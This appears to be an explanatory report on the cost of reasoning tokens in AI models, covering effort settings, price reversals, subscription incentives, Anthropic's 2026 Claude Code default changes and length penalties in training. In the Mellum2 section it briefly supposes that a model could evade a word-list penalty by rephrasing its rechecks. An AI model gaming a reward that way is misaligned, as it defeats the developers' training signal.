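A buyer who mainly wants to avoid overpaying can compare cost per task instead. Suppose two companies run the same open model, and one charges $12 for every 100 correct answers to the buyer's own questions and the other charges $9. The buyer can choose the cheaper company without knowing whether the other one invented tokens, counted them differently or let the model generate more than it needed.

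## How do effort settings, subscriptions and compute budgets change reasoning length in practice?

Cost per task depends on both the model and its settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let buyers adjust how much their models reason, but a model can still use more tokens than the buyer intended, because most of these controls only guide the length of reasoning and only a length limit guarantees a maximum.

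### Ceilings and requests

OpenAI's main control is the effort setting, which it says guides the model on how much to think. OpenAI also says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level. The available levels vary by model, and for GPT-5.6 they are none, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max, according to documentation from the software company Docker. The output limit is a separate setting.

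Anthropic offers five effort levels, from low to max. Its developer page, *Effort*, describes the setting as a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget. With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. Anthropic says that Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high, and always thinks at max, with no constraint on depth. Anthropic's apps have a similar setting. The company's user tutorial, *What does Claude's effort setting control*, says that Claude still adjusts the amount of work to the problem and that the effort setting raises or lowers the baseline.

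Docker lists two kinds of control for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 takes a number of thinking tokens, where 0 turns thinking off and −1 leaves the amount to the model. Gemini 3 takes a level from minimal to high. A thinking budget doesn't limit the length of the visible answer, so it can't cap the total bill.

| Control | What the buyer sets | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI effort | A level | Requests more or less reasoning |
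| OpenAI output limit | A number of tokens | Caps reasoning and answer together |
| Anthropic effort | A level | Requests more or less work, including tool calls |
| Anthropic output limit | A number of tokens | Caps reasoning and answer for one request |
| Gemini 2.5 thinking budget | A number of tokens | Applies to thinking only |
| Gemini 3 thinking level | A level | Requests more or less reasoning |

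Anthropic is also testing a task budget, a token allowance that the model can see and use to pace its work. The how-to site All Things How describes it as advisory, with a minimum of 20,000 tokens.

A token limit can cut off a response before the model answers, and lowering the effort setting doesn't reliably prevent this. If GPT-5.6 Sol needed 8,000 reasoning tokens for a question and the buyer had set a limit of 6,000, the buyer would pay $0.12 and get no answer. Lower effort might reduce the reasoning to 5,000 tokens and leave room for an answer, but it might not, and the answer might be worse. Anthropic advises buyers to raise the limit if the truncated responses needed the reasoning, and to lower the effort if the model was overthinking. This is sensible advice, but a buyer who can't read the reasoning has to try both to find out which was the problem.

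Anthropic's limit applies to each request, so it only loosely limits the total output of a software agent, which can make many requests for one task. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a price of $20 per million, one request can cost at most $0.32 in output, but a task with 40 requests can cost up to $12.80.

Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of the visible reply on Claude Fable 5.2, so buyers who want shorter replies have to ask for them in the prompt. Changing the effort level mid-conversation can also raise the cost. Anthropic normally stores the processed text of earlier messages and charges less for reusing it, but in its sample script, switching from high to medium effort made the system process 3,546 stored tokens again. Some newer models, including Fable 5.2, let buyers change the level without losing the stored text.

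### When the buyer leaves the setting blank

Default effort levels differ between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so a program that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level will drop from high to medium. Anthropic also warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as it did on Sonnet 5.

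Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026, five times each with effort set to high and five times each with no effort setting. The model's documented default is also high.

| | Set to high | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Average cost per request | $0.0803 | $0.0700 |
| Median cost per request | $0.0417 | $0.0409 |
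| Cost per correct answer | $0.0867 | $0.0766 |

Naming the level added about one cent per request (95% interval: 0.2 to 2 cents). Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher, but the interval runs from a 2.7-point loss to a 4.7-point gain, so the study doesn't show whether accuracy differed.

According to Anthropic's documentation, both sets of requests ran at high effort, and naming the default doesn't change the model's behaviour, so this result isn't evidence that high effort costs more and doesn't help. Moon also queued the explicit request first every time, so the order could have affected the result. Moon therefore presents the cost difference as a description of one day's requests rather than an effect of the setting.

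Chance is another possible explanation. The medians are almost the same, so a few expensive requests produced most of the gap. One request on problem 11 cost 39 cents, about a quarter of the $1.55 total difference between the two sets of 150 requests.

Problem 11 also shows how adaptive thinking can go wrong. With the effort setting blank, Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer five times, at less than a tenth of a cent each. With effort set to high, it gave some equally cheap wrong answers and one correct answer, which was the 39-cent one. The model can't have reasoned for long at a tenth of a cent, so it probably misclassified a hard problem as easy. High effort allowed the model to reason at length but did not ensure that it did.

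### What a higher setting buys

In the benchmark runs that Wani and colleagues analysed, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost. The share was lowest at low effort and on tasks with long final answers. Comparing two effort levels of the same model helps when choosing a setting. On GPQA Diamond, moving GPT-5.5 from high to xhigh raised the share from 76.7% to 85.5% and accuracy by 0.3 points, equivalent to less than one of the test's 198 questions.

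Gains also depend on the task. Moving GPT-5.2 from medium to xhigh raised its accuracy by 2.3 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it by 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench. Wani and colleagues recommend starting at medium or high and raising the level only if a test on the buyer's own tasks shows a worthwhile gain. Anthropic gives similar advice for Fable 5.2, saying that high already provides most of the gain in capability and that max often adds only a little more.

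Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, a benchmark that measures accuracy and token use together, report enough detail to put a price on the extra accuracy. They gave GPT-5.5 the same 200 maths, science and coding questions at two levels:

| | Medium | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 172 | 180 |
| Average output tokens | 4,692 | 13,271 |
| Output cost for all 200 questions | $28.20 | $79.60 |

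At medium effort, each correct answer cost about 16 cents. Moving to xhigh added eight correct answers for $51.40, or about $6.43 each. That might be worth paying to fix a bug in a payment system, but not to sort customer emails. The $6.43 figure is rough, because the gain of eight could easily have been four or twelve in another run.

### Why the price per token misleads

Switching models changes both the price per token and the number of tokens used, but sellers publish only the price in advance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, tested how often the model with the lower listed price ends up costing more. They ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, with settings meant to enable each model's full reasoning ability. They calculated the listed price by adding a model's input and output prices per million tokens, which they say is common practice,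 and compared it with each model's total bill for the same questions.

Chen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight models on nine tasks, for a total of 252 comparisons. The model with the lower listed price had the higher bill in 55 of them, or 21.8%. A revised version from May 2026 extended the study to 12 tasks, including work by software agents, and found the same reversal in 32% of 336 comparisons.

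One AIME problem from the first version, about the odds of winning a lottery, shows how this happens. Both models gave the correct answer by a similar method:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Output cost | $0.014 | $0.037 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost about a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.2 but used 25 times as many reasoning tokens. Over all nine tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527.

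To test whether reasoning tokens caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without those tokens. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs. The rest must come from differences in prompt and answer tokens, and from the way the listed price combines two prices into one. On the agent tasks in the revised version, the number of turns also mattered, since one model could take ten times as many as another on the same task.

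Which model is cheaper depends on the task, so no single ranking by actual cost would work for every buyer. GPT-5.2 cost less than Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME ($6.19 against $9.45) but more on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall ($68.70 against $41.20). The cost of an individual request is even harder to predict. When the researchers asked the same model the same question repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A buyer therefore needs to compare models on a reasonably large sample of its own requests.

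The study compares bills without adjusting for accuracy, so a model with a higher bill may have given more correct answers. In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite a lower listed price, but Haiku seems to have run without extended thinking. Among models that all used extended thinking, the paper's most severe example is one in which the model with the lower listed price cost 6.2 times as much. Buyers who run their models at medium effort might see fewer reversals, or different ones.

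*OckBench* shows that a model with a lower price per token can cost either more or less in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a much lower price per token than GPT-5.4, but at maximum effort it cost $12.60 for the 200 questions and was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4 at medium effort, which cost $9.50. DeepSeek V4 Flash used even more tokens relative to GPT-5.4, about 26 times as many, with nearly the same accuracy, but it cost only $4.70 because its price per token was about a fiftieth of GPT-5.4's.

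Small models can be especially wordy. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% right, while the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The small model used about 14 times as many tokens per correct answer, so its price per token would have to be about one-fourteenth of the large model's for a correct answer to cost the same. Du and colleagues call this an overthinking tax.

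They chose the questions on which models differed most in token use, so the gaps are probably wider than on ordinary work. But Nous Research's earlier *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* also found a gap, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. Nous Research suggests that the makers of closed models train for shorter output to cut their costs. A company that runs its own model has that incentive, and it is strongest when customers don't pay by the token.

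### When each extra token costs the provider money

A provider that charges per token usually profits from longer reasoning. Under a subscription with a fixed monthly fee F, its profit on a customer is

profit = F − c · T

where T is the number of tokens the customer uses and c is the cost of generating one. Every additional token reduces the profit, even if it improves the answer. The customer has the opposite incentive, because more reasoning costs nothing extra until it becomes too slow or uses up an allowance.

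Usage limits complicate this. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and includes a million tokens, and generating them costs the provider $16 per million (all invented figures). A light user sends 50 requests a month, while a heavy user always exhausts the allowance. If the provider shortens each output from 8,200 to 6,200 tokens, the results are:

| | Requests a month | Tokens used | Provider's profit |
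|---|---|---|---|
| Light user, 8,200 tokens | 50 | 410,000 | $13.44 |
| Light user, 6,200 tokens | 50 | 310,000 | $15.04 |
| Heavy user, 8,200 tokens | about 122 | 1,000,000 | $4.00 |
| Heavy user, 6,200 tokens | about 161 | 1,000,000 | $4.00 |

The provider saves $1.60 on the light user and nothing on the heavy user, who gets about a third more requests from the same allowance. The heavy user might well welcome the change if the answers stay good enough, but the light user gains only speed and may get worse answers.

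Competition limits how far a provider can shorten outputs. If shorter outputs led more than about 11% of light users to cancel, the lost fees would outweigh the savings. A provider could therefore profit from a small cut that few people notice, but not from one large enough to ruin the product.

When a provider is busy, shorter outputs let it serve more requests, so tokens are costly under any kind of pricing. Wani and colleagues estimate that their test server, with eight Nvidia B300 processors, costs $0.38 a minute to own and run over five years. Running Qwen3-32B, it generated 32,300 tokens a second, or about 116 million an hour, which is enough for some 14,200 requests of 8,200 tokens or 18,800 requests of 6,200. When the server has spare capacity, an extra 2,000 tokens cost almost nothing, because the owner has already paid for the machine.

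A provider that charges a flat fee can use the computing time freed by shorter reasoning to accept more subscribers or avoid turning away current ones. Capacity is usually scarcest at busy hours, so a provider concerned only with capacity would want to shorten reasoning mainly at those hours. It could also raise prices, limit usage or let responses slow down, so a shortage doesn't necessarily lead to shorter reasoning.

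### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and many people use it through subscriptions with usage limits. Anthropic added Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, with the default effort set to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, gives the company's reasons for switching to medium effort. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let users do more before they hit their usage limits. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the program, and users could choose high effort instead.

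Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, with notices at startup and a selector in the program, but most users kept the medium default. On April 7, the company restored high effort as the default, saying users had told it they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Most users kept the medium effort setting, but not necessarily because they preferred it. Some may have been satisfied, while others may not have connected the worse results with the setting. The Fortune article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop version or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, couldn't change the default. For most people, then, the provider's default determined how long the model reasoned.

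From March 26 to April 10, a caching bug unrelated to the effort setting kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This made the model forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also used up people's limits faster. The bug overlapped with the last two weeks of the medium default, so complaints from that period are poor evidence about effort.

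The other deliberate change was meant to shorten visible text. Anthropic considered its new model, Opus 4.7, too wordy, so on April 16, the day it released the model, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt (the text the program sends to the model before the user's request). The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task required more detail.

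Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. It doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

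This loss occurred even though the instruction didn't limit the hidden reasoning. The short notes that an agent writes between tool calls may help it keep track of its work, so cutting them could make its work worse. The first set of evaluations didn't detect the loss, which shows how easily a test can miss the harm from shorter output.

Wordiness in one product also does not predict wordiness elsewhere. In *OckBench*, Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 tokens per question and Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582, with similar accuracy. But Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the wordier model. Differences in tasks, effort and thinking settings could all contribute to this discrepancy.

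### Was Anthropic saving computing power?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default to save money or computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* describes speculation that the company was controlling costs or moving scarce computing power to Mythos, a more powerful model it was testing at the time. Nolan reports that some of Anthropic's competitors made similar accusations.

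There were reasons to think that Anthropic's computing capacity was tight. According to Nolan, the company had suffered repeated outages as usage grew and had tightened usage limits at peak hours. It had also announced fewer large data-centre deals than some of its rivals. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a mistake by not securing enough capacity, but this is a competitor's opinion.

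Anthropic denied the accusation and told Axios that the change had nothing to do with computing constraints or Mythos. A spokesperson said publicly that the company doesn't degrade its models to better serve demand, and Anthropic repeated in its April account that it never intentionally degrades them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the company had acted on complaints that Claude used too many tokens per task.

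The motive is hard to establish because Anthropic's stated reasons and the suspected one would lead to the same action. Shorter reasoning reduces waiting, lets customers do more within their usage limits and frees computing power. The company could be telling the truth about its reasons and still have benefited from using less computing power. Its explanation is also partly about pricing, since users would have had less reason to worry about tokens without usage limits. Reducing long waits, by contrast, would have made sense under any pricing.

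The change affected a product where a fixed fee gives the provider a reason to save tokens. Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code and says the problems did not affect its API, where programmers pay by the token. Nolan also reports that Cherny planned to test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise users, and according to Axios, Anthropic had recently moved large enterprise customers to usage-based prices. But both facts also have innocent explanations. A program that appears frozen is a particular problem for someone waiting at the screen for Claude Code, and companies are more likely to have complex engineering work that needs high effort.

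Anthropic's next steps are harder to reconcile with a lasting plan to save computing power. It restored high effort after about five weeks, and by late April Claude Code's default for Opus 4.7 was xhigh, one level above the original. Anthropic later set the default for Opus 5.5 to medium on the API, where shorter reasoning reduces what it can charge for each request. That default may not mean less reasoning than before, because medium effort on one model can use as many tokens as high effort on another.

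The best-known complaint is also inconclusive. Nolan describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had started reading fewer files before editing code, making more mistakes and needing more help. Laurenzo linked this to a reduction in thinking. Cherny replied that she was probably misreading at least part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. The behaviour she described changed between late February and early March, so some of the change may have come before Anthropic lowered the default on March 4.

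## How do training and pricing incentives differ, and does one feed into the other?

Suppose a reasoning model can solve a problem in 4,000 tokens, and a padded version of the same solution takes 5,000. The answer is identical, so the extra 1,000 tokens are worth nothing to the buyer. Their effect on training and on the provider's profit depends on the rules in force:

- Under a length-normalised loss such as GRPO's, each token's weight falls by a fifth, from 0.00025 to 0.0002 for an advantage of 1, and from −0.00025 to −0.0002 for an advantage of −1.
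- Under a hard limit of 8,000 tokens, the padding makes no difference. Under a limit of 4,500, the padded version runs out of room before it gives the answer, and a reward of 1 becomes 0.
- Under a length penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the reward falls by 0.02.
- Under a price of $20 per million tokens, the buyer pays $0.02 more. If that price is 25% above cost, the tokens cost $0.016 to generate and the provider gains $0.004.
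- Under a subscription with a fixed fee, the provider bears the same $0.016 cost and receives nothing for it.

### Comparisons in training, totals on the bill

GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group, so a length penalty doesn't discourage padding that they all share. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group contain the same 1,000 tokens of padding, for which a buyer would pay an extra $0.02 on every request. A fixed length penalty lowers every reward by 0.02, which also lowers the group's average by 0.02, so the advantages don't change. Arora and Zanette's penalty doesn't change either, because it measures each length against the average. Training can remove the padding only if some rollouts happen to leave it out.

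A provider can also set different default effort levels for subscribers and for programmers who pay by the token, but both groups normally use the same trained model, so training usually affects both. If training adds 1,000 tokens of padding to every output, the provider gains $0.004 on each request billed by the token and loses $0.016 on each request under a fixed fee. It profits from the padding only if more than 80% of requests are billed by the token. In general, the break-even share is the cost of a token divided by its price, so a provider charging twice its costs would need more than 50%. These figures assume that no customers leave and that subscribers don't use up their allowances.

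| | Training | Provider | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What or who responds | An optimizer, the software that updates the model | Managers and engineers | The customer, or whoever sets up the customer's software |
| Signal | Rewards and the loss formula | Revenue, computing costs, complaints and lost customers | The bill, the wait and the quality of the answers |
| Speed | Every update | Days for a default setting, months for a new model | The next request, if switching is easy |
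| Is intent needed? | No | Yes for gaming, but not for profiting from padding | No |
| What is visible | The full reasoning and its length | Usage and costs across all customers | The answer and a token count, usually without the full reasoning |

The developers who train a model can find padding most easily because they can read the reasoning and compare versions of the model. Under a per-token price, the buyer has the clearest reason to look for padding but sees much less.

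### Serving costs as a reason for length penalties

A provider's costs can affect training if its developers choose a reward with those costs in mind, as Meta says it did. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains that offering reasoning to "billions of users requires efficient use of reasoning tokens", and that the company's reinforcement learning therefore maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. Meta released the model on its own website and app, with only a private preview for programmers, which means few of its first users could have paid by the token. When users don't pay by the token, longer reasoning is mainly a cost to the company.

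On some tests, including AIME, Meta saw three phases during training. The model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning under the penalty, and later lengthened it again to solve more problems. The last phase suggests that extra tokens were still worthwhile under the penalty when they improved accuracy enough.

The personal blog monkfrom.earth relays token counts from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the company's set of tests, while GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million. These counts are consistent with a strong length penalty in Muse Spark's training, but the models differ in many other ways, and Muse Spark ranked behind both. A version of Muse Spark trained without the penalty would be a much better comparison.

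Meta was partly concerned with speed. It also developed a mode in which several agents reason in parallel, improving results without a much longer wait. Four agents writing 5,000 tokens each can finish in about the time one agent takes, but they use four times as many tokens. A penalty on thinking time can therefore shorten each chain of thought while the product as a whole uses more computing power.

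Effort settings are another way that deployment affects training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model designed for cheaper deployment, describes controlling reasoning effort during reinforcement learning with an exponential token penalty. The penalty has to vary between effort levels to make them differ, so the buyer's choice between a cheap answer and a thorough one depends on a trade-off that the developers built into the reward.

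The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division between products. The software company JetBrains trained an Instruct version and a Thinking version of its model, and wanted to keep reflective phrases out of the Instruct version's responses. The reward therefore included a penalty that grew with the number of words from a list of such phrases. Near the end of training, maths responses contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

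The number of listed words per 1,000 characters fell from 0.75 to 0.21, less steeply than the number per response. Together, these averages imply that responses shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. A model could evade a word list by rechecking its work in different words, but this one seems to have written much less, not just changed its vocabulary. The developers did not apply the penalty to thinking-mode responses on maths and reasoning tasks.

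Laboratories also pay for long outputs during training, before customers use the model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning for its Pro model at $2.6 million. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of that, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for the rest. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens.

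Adding 1,000 tokens to every rollout would increase the total by 0.7% to 0.9%. If generation and updating costs rose in proportion, this would add about $15,000 to $21,000 to the cost of the run. Xiaomi's graders compare several solutions to the same task and steer the model towards shorter, more token-efficient ones. This probably saves money both in training and after release, though it is hard to say which mattered more to the company.

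Other developers penalize length without any obvious commercial motive. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent trained with a penalty on successful attempts that exceed a free allowance of N tokens. For an attempt of n tokens, the reward is

R = 1 − α · ln(n / N)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at an illustrative 0.1, an attempt that is already over the allowance loses 0.022 by growing from 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, but only 0.0025 by growing from 40,000 to 41,000. The same padding therefore costs less in a long job than in a short one.

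The training software also discards any group in which every attempt succeeded, and it checks for success before applying the length penalty. This avoids the magnified length penalty that Arora and Zanette found in GRPO.

There is also a purely technical argument for brevity. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) argues that a model that has mastered a way of solving a problem must be able to represent it more efficiently, so shorter reasoning is a sign of mature ability. A developer who believed this might penalize length even if tokens were free. Moonshot's length reward for Kimi k1.5 in 2025 therefore does not by itself show that serving costs shaped the training. Meta's account is stronger evidence because the company states its reason.

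### How much of Opus 5.5's saving comes from fewer tokens?

The case is less clear for a company that earns much of its revenue from per-token prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Anthropic cut its prices per million tokens by 20%, from $5 to $4 for input and from $25 to $20 for output. If every price had fallen by 20%, a 40% saving would require 25% fewer tokens, because 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

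But the price of cache reads (reusing stored text) fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. A job that cost $10 on Opus 5, half of it for cache reads, would now cost $2 for cache reads and $4 for everything else. That saves 40% with the same number of tokens.

Cache reads make up most of the cost of coding and agent work, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. The article gives no figure, and other workloads may use the cache much less. Even so, the gap between 20% and 40% is not a reliable measure of shorter output.

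Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens and gives this as part of its explanation for the 40%, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). An early tester had Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each audit and repair a codebase of 200,000 lines. Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). That is a large difference, but it comes from a single job.

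The default effort level also complicates the comparison, because it fell from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) attributes most of the saving beyond the 20% price cut to this change. The article cites Artificial Analysis tests in which Opus 5.5 at maximum effort used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5. If these were all output tokens, a task would cost $2.38 on Opus 5.5 and $1.83 on Opus 5. A buyer who always chose maximum effort could therefore pay more after the price cut.

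At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched the score of Opus 5 at maximum effort for a little over a fifth of the cost. This suggests that the newer model needs less reasoning to reach the same score, but the reason is unclear. It may have been trained with a length penalty, or it may be more capable and make fewer false starts.

In its account of the Claude Code problems, Anthropic says it used model training, prompting and product changes to reduce verbosity while preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7. It doesn't describe the training method or say how much the training shortened the output. Since many people use Claude Code through subscriptions, shorter output would also have saved the company money.

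A newer model can cost more to use than its predecessor. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices. Anthropic says the model's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems, so the higher bill could reflect useful work, padding or both. Opus 4.7's lower token use in *OckBench* suggests that the increase depends on the task.

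If a buyer's workload becomes 40% cheaper, Anthropic has to sell about 67% more of that work to keep its revenue the same. The price cut makes sense if it wins enough customers, or if customers do much more with the cheaper model. A company that charges by the token can therefore have an incentive to use fewer tokens per task when buyers compare total costs.

### Is any laboratory known to have trained for longer output to raise revenue?

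None of these laboratory reports describes such a case. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that a provider could profit from excess test-time compute, but they name no company that trained a model for this purpose. The documented effect of serving costs on training is to encourage shorter output.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no company has trained a model to pad its output. A company that did so would have good reason to keep quiet, whereas one that trains for shorter output can advertise the savings. A reward for longer reasoning also might not raise suspicion, because developers use such rewards to encourage more thorough work.

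Still, training is an awkward way to sell more tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues compare a provider's move in their game to a minor release that changes how the model uses test-time compute, without further training. A provider could make such a change quickly, limit it to some tasks or customers, and reverse it if people left. Longer reasoning learned in training would be harder to remove and would add to the cost of serving subscribers.

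Developers seem more likely to neglect excess length than to plan it. They might notice that a model writes more than it needs to and decide that fixing it isn't worth the expense, particularly if most customers pay by the token. Pricing would then affect training without anyone adding a reward for length.

### Cheaper training, longer output

Training choices can also raise deployment costs by accident. In *The Price of Reasoning*, Jungo and An (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to translate Swiss legal texts. They rewarded the right format and a close match to a reference translation, but the reward didn't depend on the length of the reasoning.

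They trained one version of each model to reason before translating and another to leave its reasoning section empty. They then tested every version with thinking switched on and off. These are the results for about 18,100 sentence pairs with thinking switched on:

- The 4-billion-parameter model generated 8.08 million tokens if it had trained with thinking and 19.85 million if it had not, an increase of about 145%.
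- The 9-billion-parameter model generated 6.27 million tokens if it had trained with thinking and 20.67 million if it had not, an increase of 230%.

That is about 650 and 800 extra tokens per translation. The extra tokens did not improve translation overall. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the smaller model scored 81.05 without thinking in training and 82.05 with it. The larger model scored 82.32 and 82.50, a difference too small to matter much. On another measure, the longer outputs did very slightly better.

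The likely explanation is that the models trained without thinking kept reasoning habits from their earlier training. Their reasoning sections were empty during reinforcement learning, so no update acted directly on the reasoning text. The models trained with thinking could learn that shorter reasoning was enough for this task. But Jungo and An don't report token counts for the original models, so we can't tell from their results whether training with thinking shortened the reasoning, training without thinking lengthened it, or both.

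Leaving out the reasoning cut the cost of training the smaller model from $12.56 to $5.46, based on the researchers' estimate of $0.79 an hour for hardware. But translating the test set with thinking switched on then cost $0.86 instead of $0.24. At that rate, the $7.10 saved in training would be gone after about 11.5 runs through the test set, or some 207,000 translations. The larger model's saving would be gone after about 171,000.

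Who pays these later costs depends on the contract. If a provider charged 25% more than its costs for the smaller model and lost no customers, its profit per run through the test set would be 21.5 cents with the cheaper training and 6 cents with the more expensive training. Under a fixed fee, the cheaper training would instead cost the provider an extra 62 cents per run.
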